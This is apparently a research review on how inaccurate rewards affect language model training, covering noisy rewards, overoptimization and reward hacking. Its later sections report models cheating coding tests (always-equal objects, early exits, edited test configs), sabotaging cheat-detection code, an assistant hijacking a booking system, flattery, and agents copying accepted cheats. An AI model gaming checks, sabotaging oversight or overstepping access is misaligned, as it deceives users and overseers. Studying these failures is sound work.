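Best-of-n does better when answers are either right or wrong. If the best policy draws evenly from the correct answers, it makes no output more than $C$ times as probable, so a modest $n$ comes close to the best possible guarantee. This may be why Huang and colleagues often found little difference between the two methods in practice. On school mathematics problems, choosing the best of 8,192 answers with the smallest of four reward models lowered accuracy by 5.6 percent relative to the base model, while the cautious method raised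 it by 0.9 percent. With the largest reward model, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1 percent and the cautious method by 12.4 percent.

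## Do AI systems learn well from inaccurate rewards?

Best-of-n uses a proxy once per prompt, so one large error can determine which response the user gets. Reinforcement learning uses the proxy over many small updates, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. Since 2025, several groups have measured how much error this kind of training tolerates, usually by deliberately corrupting a reward they trust.

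### Rewards flipped at random

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open language model, on 57,000 mathematics problems. A program gave each answer a reward of 1 if it matched the answer key and 0 otherwise. The researchers then flipped some of these rewards at random, so that some wrong answers earned 1 and some right ones earned 0. Before training, the model solved about 5 percent of MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems. Accurate rewards raised its best score to 75.85 percent, and rewards with 40 percent flipped still raised it to 72.02 percent. When 50 percent were flipped, the reward was unrelated to whether the answer was correct, and training collapsed.

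Training on programming problems gave a similar result. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained the newer Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems, with a reward equal to the share of tests that its code passed. Accurate rewards raised its score on 90 other problems from 48.7 to 89.0 out of 100. Flipping up to 20 percent of the rewards lowered the final score by less than 1 point on average, and flipping 30 percent lowered it by about 2. Flipping 40 percent or more lowered it much further. Each setting had only three to six runs, so the true loss at 20 percent could be almost 3 points.

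Other models tolerate fewer inaccurate rewards. Lv and colleagues repeated their test on Llama-3.1-8B, which had gained much less from accurate rewards, and its score fell to zero when they flipped 30 percent of the rewards.

### Why random errors average out

Let $f_-$ be the chance that a checker rejects a correct answer, and $f_+$ the chance that it accepts an incorrect one. A correct answer then earns $1-f_-$ on average and an incorrect one earns $f_+$. The difference is

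$$J=1-f_--f_+$$

Most of these experiments use *GRPO* (group relative policy optimization), which draws several answers to each question and makes an answer more probable if its reward is above the group's average and less probable if it is below. Adding the same amount to every reward changes nothing, so the average push towards correct answers depends on $J$. If the checker makes each kind of error 40 percent of the time, $J$ is 0.2, so the push is a fifth as strong as with a perfect checker but still in the right direction.

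A single comparison with such a checker is very unreliable. Given one correct and one incorrect answer, it scores the correct one higher 36 percent of the time, the incorrect one higher 16 percent of the time, and both the same otherwise. But over 100 such pairs, the correct answers have a more than 99 percent chance of getting the higher total score.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turned this reasoning into an equation for the probability $p$ that the system answers a question incorrectly:

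$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the rewards. If $J$ is positive, $p$ falls towards zero. If $J$ is zero, learning stalls, and if $J$ is negative, the system gets steadily worse. As long as $J$ stays above zero, noise should affect only the speed of learning, and a $J$ of 0.5 should require roughly twice as many steps. When Rad and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-3B to write Python, improvement did turn into decline as $J$ fell below zero.

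The threshold is 50 percent only if both error rates are equal. A checker that accepts 70 percent of incorrect answers still has a $J$ of 0.2 if it rejects 10 percent of correct ones.

The prediction that noise affects only the speed of learning is too optimistic for real training, which stops after a fixed number of steps. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of imperfect checkers, reports that Rad and colleagues' system scored 20.8 with accurate rewards. With $J$ at 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were wrong rejections and 14.6 when most were wrong acceptances.

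A KL penalty makes part of the loss permanent, because the noise shrinks the average benefit of a correct answer but not the penalty for moving away from the base distribution. Penalized training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^{J/\beta}$, according to the tilting formula. The table applies this formula to a system that initially answers correctly 10 percent of the time, with $\beta$ at 0.1.

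| Rate of both kinds of error | $J$ | Final share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 99.96% |
| 10% | 0.8 | 99.7% |
| 20% | 0.6 | 98% |
| 30% | 0.4 | 86% |
| 40% | 0.2 | 45% |
| 50% | 0 | 10% |
| 60% | −0.2 | 1.5% |

Raising the error rate from 0 to 20 percent lowers performance by about 2 percentage points, and raising it from 20 to 40 percent lowers it by more than 50. This is a flat maximum in the error rate, which occurs because the accurate reward was much stronger than necessary. With $\beta$ at 0.5, accurate rewards would bring the system to only 45 percent, and an error rate of 10 percent would lower that to 35. The penalty may partly explain why results differ so much between experiments. Lv and colleagues used no penalty, while Gupta and Joshi describe a study with a penalty and a fixed training length in which random flips lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points,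 depending largely on the model.

### Errors that fall unevenly or repeat

Two checkers with the same error rate can affect learning differently. Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for all answers to a question together, reasoning that flipping them one by one would only slow learning. Plesner and colleagues' results suggest that separate flips do more harm. At a flip rate of 10 percent, flipping whole groups lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.891, while flipping each answer's reward separately lowered it to 0.864, though they ran the test with separate flips only twice.

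This may be because GRPO scores each answer relative to the others in its group. If all eight answers in a group are wrong but the checker marks them all correct, they earn the same reward and the system learns nothing from them. If the checker marks only one of them correct, that answer's reward is 2.6 standard deviations above the group's average, and training strongly reinforces the wrong answer.

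Plesner and colleagues also drew new errors each time a problem came up. A wrong entry in an answer key causes the same error every time, so repetition doesn't average it out. The damage depends on whether the system ever gives that wrong answer. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) calls a wrong label active if the system can produce the answer and inactive if it can't. An active label rewards a mistake the system already makes, while an inactive one wastes the question because no answer earns a reward.

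Arbitrary wrong labels usually have little effect on training. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) altered answers by adding or subtracting small numbers, and training still worked well with 60 percent of the labels wrong. With 90 percent wrong, the system did worse than one trained on a single correct example, even though about 120 of its labels were still correct.

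*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced some of the correct answers used in training with the model's most common wrong answer. In most of the seven combinations of model and subject it tested, replacing up to 30 percent of the answers did little harm. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70 percent replaced. Llama learned the wrong mathematics answers almost as readily as the right ones.

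The strongest evidence that inaccurate rewards harm learning comes from *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026). Zhu and Kang rechecked a set of supposedly wrong labels from earlier research and found that at least 16 percent were correct. They removed these and trained the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on only the wrong labels. It scored 8.5 to 10 points lower, depending on the test, than when trained on correct labels. They also checked 600 examples of turning questions into database queries and corrected the human errors, which appeared in 62 percent of them. Training on the original examples gave 5 to 12 percent lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones.

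"Destructive" is a strong word for these losses. With 10 percent of the labels wrong, the loss in mathematics was only 1.5 points. More surprisingly, a system trained entirely on wrong answers lost no more than 10 points.

### When random rewards work too

Shao, Li and colleagues had already found a similar result with the same model in *Spurious Rewards* (2025). They replaced the correct reward with progressively worse ones and measured the gain on MATH-500, where the model started at 49.4 percent.

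| Reward given for | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| A correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing (a coin flip) | 21.4 |
| Putting an answer in a box, right or wrong | 13.8 |

Zhu and Kang later rechecked the supposedly wrong answers in the third row and found that some were right, which may help explain why training on them worked. That can't explain the gain from coin-flip rewards. But Llama and OLMo, two other families of open models, gained little from the bad rewards or got worse.

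Shao and colleagues attribute the difference to habits Qwen already had. Before this training, the model wrote Python code in 65 percent of its answers, although it couldn't run the code. Its answers were correct 60.9 percent of the time with code and 28 percent without. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers containing code to more than 90 percent. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points without any training. The same opening lowered the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points.

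A random reward can strengthen a habit because of *clipping*, a rule that limits how far one update can change the probability of each token. Once a token's probability has moved past the limit, rewards that would push it further have no effect, but rewards that would push it back still do. With random rewards, this pulls the probability back towards its old value. But if a token starts at 85 percent and the limit is a 20 percent change, the upper limit is 102 percent, which the token can never reach. Clipping can then pull its probability back up after a fall but not down after a rise, so likely tokens become more likely. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, scores rose in some runs and fell in others, apparently by chance.

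In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suggest instead that Qwen had already seen the test. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem. It reproduced the rest of the problem word for word 54.6 percent of the time and gave the right answer 53.6 percent of the time. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8 and 2.4 percent. When tested on problems published after its release, Qwen completed none.

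Wu and colleagues then trained Qwen on newly generated arithmetic, which it could not have memorized. Accurate rewards produced steady improvement, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and reversed rewards quickly ruined performance. They also found that part of the gain on MATH-500 came from making up for a low starting score, since the untrained model scores much better without the chat formatting that testers usually add.

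The arithmetic result doesn't rule out the first explanation, because a habit that helps with word problems may not help with long sums. Both explanations could also be true, with clipping strengthening whatever the model already tends to do, including reciting memorized answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the effect to particular layers that shift Qwen towards memorized answers. But Gupta and Joshi cite research that found gains in models outside the Qwen family and judged the bias from clipping too small to explain them. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change how varied the outputs are.

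According to all of these explanations, the random reward did not teach the model mathematics. In the February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues write that such gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". This affects how to interpret the experiments with flipped rewards, because a system can do nearly as well with a bad reward as with a good one simply because it had little to learn from the good one.

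Lv and colleagues also trained Qwen-2.5-7B with a reward for phrases such as "first, I need to", without checking any answers. The score peaked at 70.21 percent, though it later fell as the outputs grew too long to finish. When answers were checked, flipping 40 percent of the rewards lost about a twentieth of the possible gain over the starting score of 5 percent, but two-thirds of the possible gain over the 70.21 percent reached without checking answers.

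This doubt applies less to the programming results. Plesner and colleagues' system fell well short of its usual score once the flip rate reached 40 percent, which suggests that it needed informative rewards. Lv and colleagues' system also collapsed at a flip rate of 50 percent, so random rewards fail to help with at least some combinations of Qwen model and algorithm.

### Why accuracy is a poor guide to training results

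Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of comparisons or answers it gets right. Lv and colleagues tested how well this predicts the result of training. They built three reward models for open-ended questions, with accuracies of 85, 75 and 65 percent, and trained Qwen-2.5-7B against each. In head-to-head comparisons, the system trained with the best reward model beat the one trained with the middle one by a margin of 4 percent, and the one trained with the worst by about 25 percent. They compared only 200 questions, too few to tell a 4 percent margin from none, but raising accuracy from 75 to 85 percent evidently mattered less than raising it from 65 to 75 percent.

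Accuracy leaves out how strongly a reward model distinguishes between outputs. The least accurate of the three gave most outputs scores near the middle of the scale, with about a third of the variance of the best one's scores. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that low variance slows training however accurate the reward model is. In the simplest case, the system has one adjustable number for each possible output $y$. Raising that number changes the average reward $V$ at the rate

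$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-V\big)$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the output's probability and $r(y)$ its score. If the scores are all close to their average, every one of these rates is close to zero, and the system has almost no slope to climb.

A reward model that ranks answers less accurately can produce faster improvement early in training. For example, three equally likely answers might have true values of 0, 0.9 and 1. One reward model scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, ranking every pair correctly. Another scores them 0, 1 and 0.9, ranking one of the three pairs incorrectly. At the start of training, the second raises true value about 60 times as fast. With unlimited time and no KL penalty, the first would be better, because training with it eventually leads to the best answer, while training with the second leads to the answer worth 0.9. GRPO removes most of the difference in speed by dividing rewards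 by their standard deviation within each group, so the result matters most for algorithms that use the raw scores.

The variance in rewards depends on the outputs a system produces. Razin and colleagues therefore conclude that the same reward model can work well for training one language model and poorly for training another, a difference that a single accuracy figure can't show.

A checker's accuracy also depends on how often the system is right. If only 5 percent of the system's answers are correct, a checker that rejects everything is 95 percent accurate, but the system learns nothing from it because $J$ is zero. A checker that accepts every correct answer and a fifth of the incorrect ones is only 81 percent accurate, but its $J$ is 0.8.

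Recent comparisons confirm that a reward's accuracy is at best a rough guide to how well it trains a system. Gupta and Joshi report that a much more accurate checker of mathematics answers improved the trained system by only 0.8 points. A judge that worked through checklists scored below specialized reward models on RewardBench, a standard accuracy test, but produced better systems. Large differences in accuracy do seem to matter. In one study, judges that were at most 81 percent accurate left systems worse than before training, while those that were at least 92 percent accurate improved them.

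A checker's accuracy can also depend on which system it is checking. One checker that works without an answer key rejected 68 percent of a weak language model's wrong answers but only 17 percent of a strong one's. Gupta and Joshi note that researchers measured this on fixed outputs, so nobody has yet shown that checkers with answer keys become less accurate in the same way during training.

### Errors about how people choose

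The standard formula for fitting a reward model to human comparisons treats every choice of a lower-valued output as a random mistake. If people choose in some other way, the fitted rewards will be wrong even with unlimited data.

Some departures from the formula are harmless. If someone is half as sensitive to differences as the formula assumes, the fitted gaps will be half their true size, but the ranking will be right. Under a KL penalty, halving the gaps has the same effect as doubling $\beta$.

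Other departures change the ranking. *Human irrationality* (2021) simulated a person who looks only a few steps ahead and walks towards a nearby reward, missing a better one further away. An observer who assumes that she considered both will conclude that the distant reward can't be worth much more. An observer who knew how she chose could allow for her short-sightedness, and in these simulations using the wrong model of the person did far more harm than the irrationality itself.

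In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied how accurate the model of human choice has to be. They proved that, in the worst case, a tiny bias in behaviour can cause an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. But they also proved that, under further assumptions that they consider reasonable, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person. They tested their conclusions on control tasks, using both simulated and human data.

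The standard formula illustrates both. If a person prefers one output 99.99 percent of the time, the fitted gap between the two scores is 9.2. If slips of the finger lower that to 99.9 percent, the gap falls to 6.9. The change in behaviour is less than a tenth of a percentage point, and nearer to certainty an even smaller change would reduce the gap by as much. But if every choice probability lies between 10 and 90 percent, misjudging one by a percentage point shifts the gap by at most about 0.11.

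The second result is encouraging for efforts to improve reward models gradually. If the error in the reward is small for every output, the $2\varepsilon$ guarantee applies, and halving the error in the model of human choice halves the bound on the final loss. The first result is a reason not to assume this without checking, particularly where people nearly always choose the same way.

### The errors that these experiments leave out

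In most of the experiments, researchers chose the errors at random, so the system could gain nothing by seeking them out. Training was also fairly short: Shao and colleagues trained for 300 steps, and scores in Lv and colleagues' experiments levelled off within 150. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a system, 44 use a Qwen model, and few train a model with more than 32 billion parameters. The results support the limited claim that random errors do little harm to a capable model under moderate optimization pressure.

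Plesner and colleagues tested more natural errors by replacing the program that ran the code with a language model judge that predicted whether the code would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the system's best score was 0.871, close to the 0.900 it reached with accurate tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it was 0.704, far worse than with 30 percent of the rewards flipped at random. Each figure comes from a single run, and the judges differ in both how often they err and what kinds of errors they make.

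Errors in human feedback are often biased in one direction. In the talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024) describes a user who asks an assistant to book a table at a full restaurant. The assistant hacks the booking system and puts the user's name on someone else's reservation. The user sees a confirmed booking and approves. More feedback of this kind would only reinforce the reward model's high rating of such bookings.

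Dragan also describes features that never appear during training, so nobody can penalize them, and features that are good only in small amounts. For example, a few emojis may make an answer friendlier, and a little persuasion may help a student learn. A reward model trained only on small amounts of either can give it a positive weight and keep rewarding more of it. Flipping rewards at random can't reveal this kind of error, which shows up only when the system produces something more extreme than the training data.

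## When has a small flaw in a reward had large effects?

A reward that looks nearly right can still do serious damage if developers optimize against it for too long, if a more capable system finds a strategy that weaker ones missed, or if a behavior learned on one flawed task spreads to others.

### Optimizing past the peak

Finding out when a proxy stops helping requires measuring true value throughout optimization, which is expensive if people do the judging. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this expense by replacing people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treating its scores, which they called gold scores, as the true value. For proxies, they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of the large model's preferences between pairs of outputs.

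When they optimized a language model against one of these proxies, the gold score rose at first and then fell. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, they found that two simple curves fit the gain in gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

$\alpha$ reflects how much each step away from the starting model gains at first, and $\beta$ reflects how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. Both depend on the proxy and on the method. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 outputs, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve can't be right very close to the starting point, because its slope would be infinite there.

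The best-of-n curve also has a flat maximum. Suppose the gold score peaks at $d=2$, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 147 outputs. The formula then gives three-quarters of the maximum gain at both $d=1$, or about 6 outputs, and $d=3$, or about 22,000, so a developer who gets $n$ wrong by a factor of ten loses little. The gain doesn't fall back to zero until about 24 million outputs.

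The margin for error is smaller in reinforcement learning, where the curve returns to zero when $d$ is about 2.7 times its value at the peak. Without a penalty, the KL divergence in these experiments grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the steps. Training for about 2.7 times as long as the ideal would therefore cancel all the improvement.

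Larger reward models gave better results. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same $\alpha$ for reward models of every size, so the benefit of greater size came from a smaller $\beta$, which delays the decline. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but going over the same comparisons four times made no difference.

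A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A KL penalty didn't improve the gold score at a given KL divergence. It only made training settle earlier, as early stopping would, though Gao and colleagues warn that this could depend on their training settings. Reinforcement learning also used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so KL is a poor scale for comparing the two methods.

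Independent, normally distributed errors would not have made the gold score fall, so Gao and colleagues conclude that the proxies had some other fault. The proxies may have been much less accurate on the outputs that optimization favoured than on those they were trained on. The flaw would then be small only on average over the base distribution.

Some methods train a language model directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements as the true value and found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods well. Correcting for the models' tendency to write longer answers did not stop the decline. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), developers can slow overoptimization by collecting new comparisons and retraining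 the reward model as the system changes, but each round helps less than the one before.

Gao and colleagues had no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one for a model in which true values are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. If a developer has $M$ comparisons and allows a KL divergence of at most $K$, then

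$$\text{gain in true value}\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all possible responses that would suit a given prompt. The comparisons reveal nothing about responses that don't appear in them, so the gain can't exceed what someone could get by picking the best suitable response that does appear. If $p$ is 1 percent, 3,000 comparisons support a KL divergence of about 4.1, and 300,000 support about 8.7. Beyond that point, more optimization cannot raise the guaranteed ceiling, and it may do harm. A hundred times as much data raises the ceiling by only about 45 percent.

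Aouad and colleagues repeated the earlier experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The highest gold score they could reach grew roughly with the square root of $\log M$, in line with the formula, even after they added noise that changed about a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, though, growth in proportion to $\log M$ itself fitted about equally well. They picked the best $n$ using the gold scores, which a developer relying on real people could do only roughly. They also reweighted a fixed set of sampled outputs instead of running reinforcement learning.

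True performance can fall much further when a reward contains a loophole that always works. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, an open coding model, on competition programming problems. The reward was the share of tests the model's program passed in an incomplete set, and a fuller set measured true performance. A program could cheat the incomplete tests by returning an object that counts as equal to anything, exiting before the tests ran, or altering the file that configured them.

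The average score on the incomplete tests climbed to 0.86. The true score peaked at 0.49 around step 100, then fell to 0.12 as the share of cheating programs approached 65 percent. The average error was small at the start because few programs cheated, but the uniform error, which is the largest error on any single program, was almost the full length of the scale.

Repairing part of the flaw helped little. At about step 180, Beigi and colleagues copied the model and continued training the copies with different rewards. In three copies, they closed two of the three loopholes. Within 60 steps, 49 to 61 percent of each copy's programs used the remaining one. In another copy, they switched to the full tests, and cheating fell from 40 percent to 3 percent. When they brought back the flawed tests after 80 steps, cheating passed 25 percent again within 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first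 time.

### When a better agent finds a worse strategy

Like longer training, a larger network, finer control or better information can help an agent find new strategies. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, using four simulated environments: road traffic, an epidemic, a video game in which a plane flies along a river, and insulin treatment for a patient with diabetes. They wrote a true reward and one or more flawed proxies for each environment, nine proxies in all, and trained agents of different sizes on the proxies.

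The table shows whether true reward fell as the agents grew, and whether it fell suddenly along with a change of strategy.

| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | True reward fell | Sudden change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for changing lanes too small | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed counts only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
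| Epidemic | Penalty for harm to health too small | No | No |
| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Game | Smooth movement counts too little | No | No |
| Game | Surviving without shooting replaces points | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk replaces financial cost | Yes | No |

Only one of the four wrong weights did harm, compared with four of the other five flaws. This fits the older finding that moderately wrong weights often do little harm, although we can't tell from nine proxies, chosen by researchers who were looking for failures, how common either result is. The game's wrong weight also did more harm than the table suggests. Using larger agents did not lower the true reward, but training an agent for longer eventually did.

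The clearest sudden change came in the traffic simulation, where the agent controlled cars joining a motorway from a slip road. Small agents merged their cars, slowing the other traffic a little, but larger ones stopped theirs on the slip road and never merged. This raised the average speed because the far more numerous cars already on the motorway no longer had to slow down. It also greatly lengthened the average commute because the stopped cars made no progress.

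Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 20 cars are on the motorway and one is waiting to join. If it merges, it travels at 25 metres per second and the others at 28, for an average of 27.9. If it stays put, it travels at 0 and the others at 30, for an average of 28.6. Stopping improves the proxy by less than 3 percent. Over a kilometre, however, the average journey takes 36 seconds if the car merges and more than 60 if it waits for ten minutes.

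Average speed is a good substitute for journey time as long as every car keeps moving at a normal pace. As a car's speed approaches zero, its journey time grows without limit, but its contribution to the average speed falls only to zero. The proxy is therefore nearly right around the sensible strategy and very wrong around a distant one. This is the case of two separate peaks, which the second-order formula misses. If a small agent finds only the nearer peak, its behavior can't be used to predict what a larger agent will do.

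In the epidemic simulation, the flawed reward left out an attribute. The larger agent imposed restrictions early, which kept intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues counted this as worse because restrictions without visible illness could cause public unrest, but someone who cared only about health and the economy would call it an improvement. The larger insulin agents reduced the patient's risk but used more insulin, which is a failure only for a patient who puts cost first. These two cases show that agents diverge from the true reward the researchers chose, but not that most people would dislike the result.

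In most of the environments, the proxy and true rewards were positively correlated even among the trained agents. Pan and colleagues estimated each correlation from 30 runs. The two rewards can be correlated across a single agent's runs even when switching to another strategy lowers the true reward in every run.

Recent studies of language models often find the opposite trend, with larger models cheating less. *SpecBench* (2026) gave coding agents long programming tasks with some tests visible and others hidden. Both strong and weak models passed nearly all the visible tests, but the weaker ones did much worse on the hidden tests because they had written code that fitted the visible tests without building a working system. The gap between visible and hidden test scores shrank as general ability rose, but it never disappeared.

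*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared models of 2 to 32 billion parameters under two reward designs. Larger models cheated less, but the weaker design pointed in the wrong direction at every size. Even with the better design and clean data, the largest model's cheating rate was 11.9 percent.

The two trends are compatible, because ability helps a model both to solve a task properly and to find a way around it. Which effect matters more depends on how often proper solutions and cheating each earn the reward. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) tested this on small models that started to solve tasks properly during training and later went back to cheating. With easier tasks, Phi-4-mini no longer went back to cheating, but Llama-3.2-3B, which still solved fewer of them, continued to do so. The researchers then limited how many correct solutions could influence each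 update. The lower the limit, the sooner both models returned to cheating.

A more capable model may thus be safer only on tasks it can solve. Pan and colleagues' traffic agents could always have merged, but stopping brought more reward, so greater ability only made that strategy available. *SpecBench* also compares finished models that developers trained in different ways, so its trend could partly reflect better training.

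### When the flaw spreads to other tasks

The flat maximum argument assumes that an error in the reward for one situation affects only choices in that situation. This assumption fails in training because every task adjusts the same parameters. Training also combines several rewards, and an error in one can upset the balance among them.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but they can also favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this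 and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

OpenAI had tested many of the changes separately, and each had looked beneficial. Under the second-order formula, if three changes each push a model the same distance towards flattery, together they push it three times as far and cause nine times the loss of a single change. A loss too small to notice in any one test could then be obvious in the combined model. Alternatively, the changes may have crossed a threshold, as in the earlier example of an answer that switched from all substance to all flattery. OpenAI gives no weights, so we can't tell from its account which explanation is right or how small the new signal was.

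OpenAI's checks before release did not catch the flattery. None of the standard tests measured it. A trial with a small number of users went well, but it relied partly on thumbs-up ratings and on which answers users preferred, so it shared the weakness of the new reward. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the measurements looked good, and later called this the wrong decision.

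A reward that covers only a small share of outputs can also affect all the others. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' odd habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to a reward for one optional personality, Nerdy. This personality produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions of goblins, so these mentions were almost 80 times as common in its responses as in others. The reward gave higher scores to answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2 percent of the datasets that OpenAI checked.

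OpenAI had applied this reward only when the instructions asked for the Nerdy personality, but during training, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion without those instructions. Some of the outputs then became training examples for later models, which reinforced the habit. GPT-5.5 also had it, although OpenAI never released that model with the Nerdy personality. The case is good evidence of how far the effects of a narrow flaw can spread, but it is little help in judging how serious such effects will be, because a few unwanted mentions of goblins do little damage.

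In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a more serious kind of spread in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real coding tasks from Anthropic's training where those cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also began to behave badly on tasks where cheating earned it nothing. When asked to work on code for detecting this sort of cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12 percent of the time. When asked about its goals, it often reasoned about hiding harmful ones.

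Safety training on ordinary conversations made the model behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. Three remedies worked better: preventing the cheating, safety training on a wider range of situations, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable, a method called *inoculation prompting*. With inoculation prompting, the model still cheated, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75 to 90 percent. This suggests that the damage depended largely on whether the instructions allowed the cheating. Learning to take a permitted shortcut need not teach a model to break rules in general.

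The flaw was small, affecting only how programs passed their tests. It caused harm elsewhere because the model learned more than how to maximize the flawed reward, so the flat maximum argument doesn't cover this case. The researchers had taught the model about the cheats in advance, so the study shows what can happen once a model has learned to cheat, but is weaker evidence about how often a model would learn to cheat on its own.

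Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the study on open models, with more mixed results. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, they trained two Olmo models and two GPT-OSS models. When the instructions described the cheats and asked the models not to use them, all four learned to cheat under most settings. When the models knew of the cheats only from documents in their earlier training, only the Olmo models learned to use them.

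How often the models misbehaved elsewhere depended heavily on the test. One Olmo model trained on the documents was willing to frame a colleague in 65 percent of trials, but gave misaligned answers to only 2.5 percent of one set of general questions. Its average across the tests was 12.8 percent. Some of this may not have come from cheating, because a comparison model that had no chance to cheat also drifted slightly towards misbehaviour. In two of the four models, training on the documents raised misbehaviour before reinforcement learning began. Golechha and colleagues also found that a KL penalty could leave a model cheating while its written reasoning described an honest attempt.

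Other studies support this pattern. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that cheating learned in its test environment carried over to unfamiliar kinds of task, even in fairly weak models. Beigi and colleagues measured how well their coding model could recognize and explain a loophole at each stage of training. This measure accounted for 77 percent of the variation in how often the model gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to coding. Both rose during training, so the correlation alone is weak evidence of a link, but the measure began to rise about 45 steps before the rate of misaligned answers did.

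In September 2026, after Claude models had broken into outside systems during security tests, Anthropic reported that newer models behaved better and suggested that updated training environments were the reason. It was working to fix or remove the environments that rewarded misaligned behaviour. It also said that reward hacking becomes harder to reduce as models advance, and that its pre-release checks had not revealed how severe the misalignment was.

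### When agents copy each other's cheating

Cheating can spread even when nobody is training the models. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on 20,111 AI agents, all using released models with fixed parameters. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. Agents could instead submit correct code that failed it or report the fault.

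When agents using the main model worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Vaid then put agents into teams with a shared record of their teammates' programs. Of the agents who saw a cheating program labeled "accepted" in that record, 94 percent also cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest programs. But Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 trials and reported the faulty test every time.

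The original flaw was just one wrong test. But the argument that random errors cancel out assumes they are independent, and here one wrongly accepted program changed what many other agents did next. Acceptance could influence agents even when they had no example to copy. When Vaid gave single agents an empty record and told them that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 who had an empty record but no such message.

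Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered copying only from 96 to 68 percent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and rejected all but one of 172 cheats. Other agents can still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass the test, and 59 of the 172 agents who saw the cheats cheated anyway.

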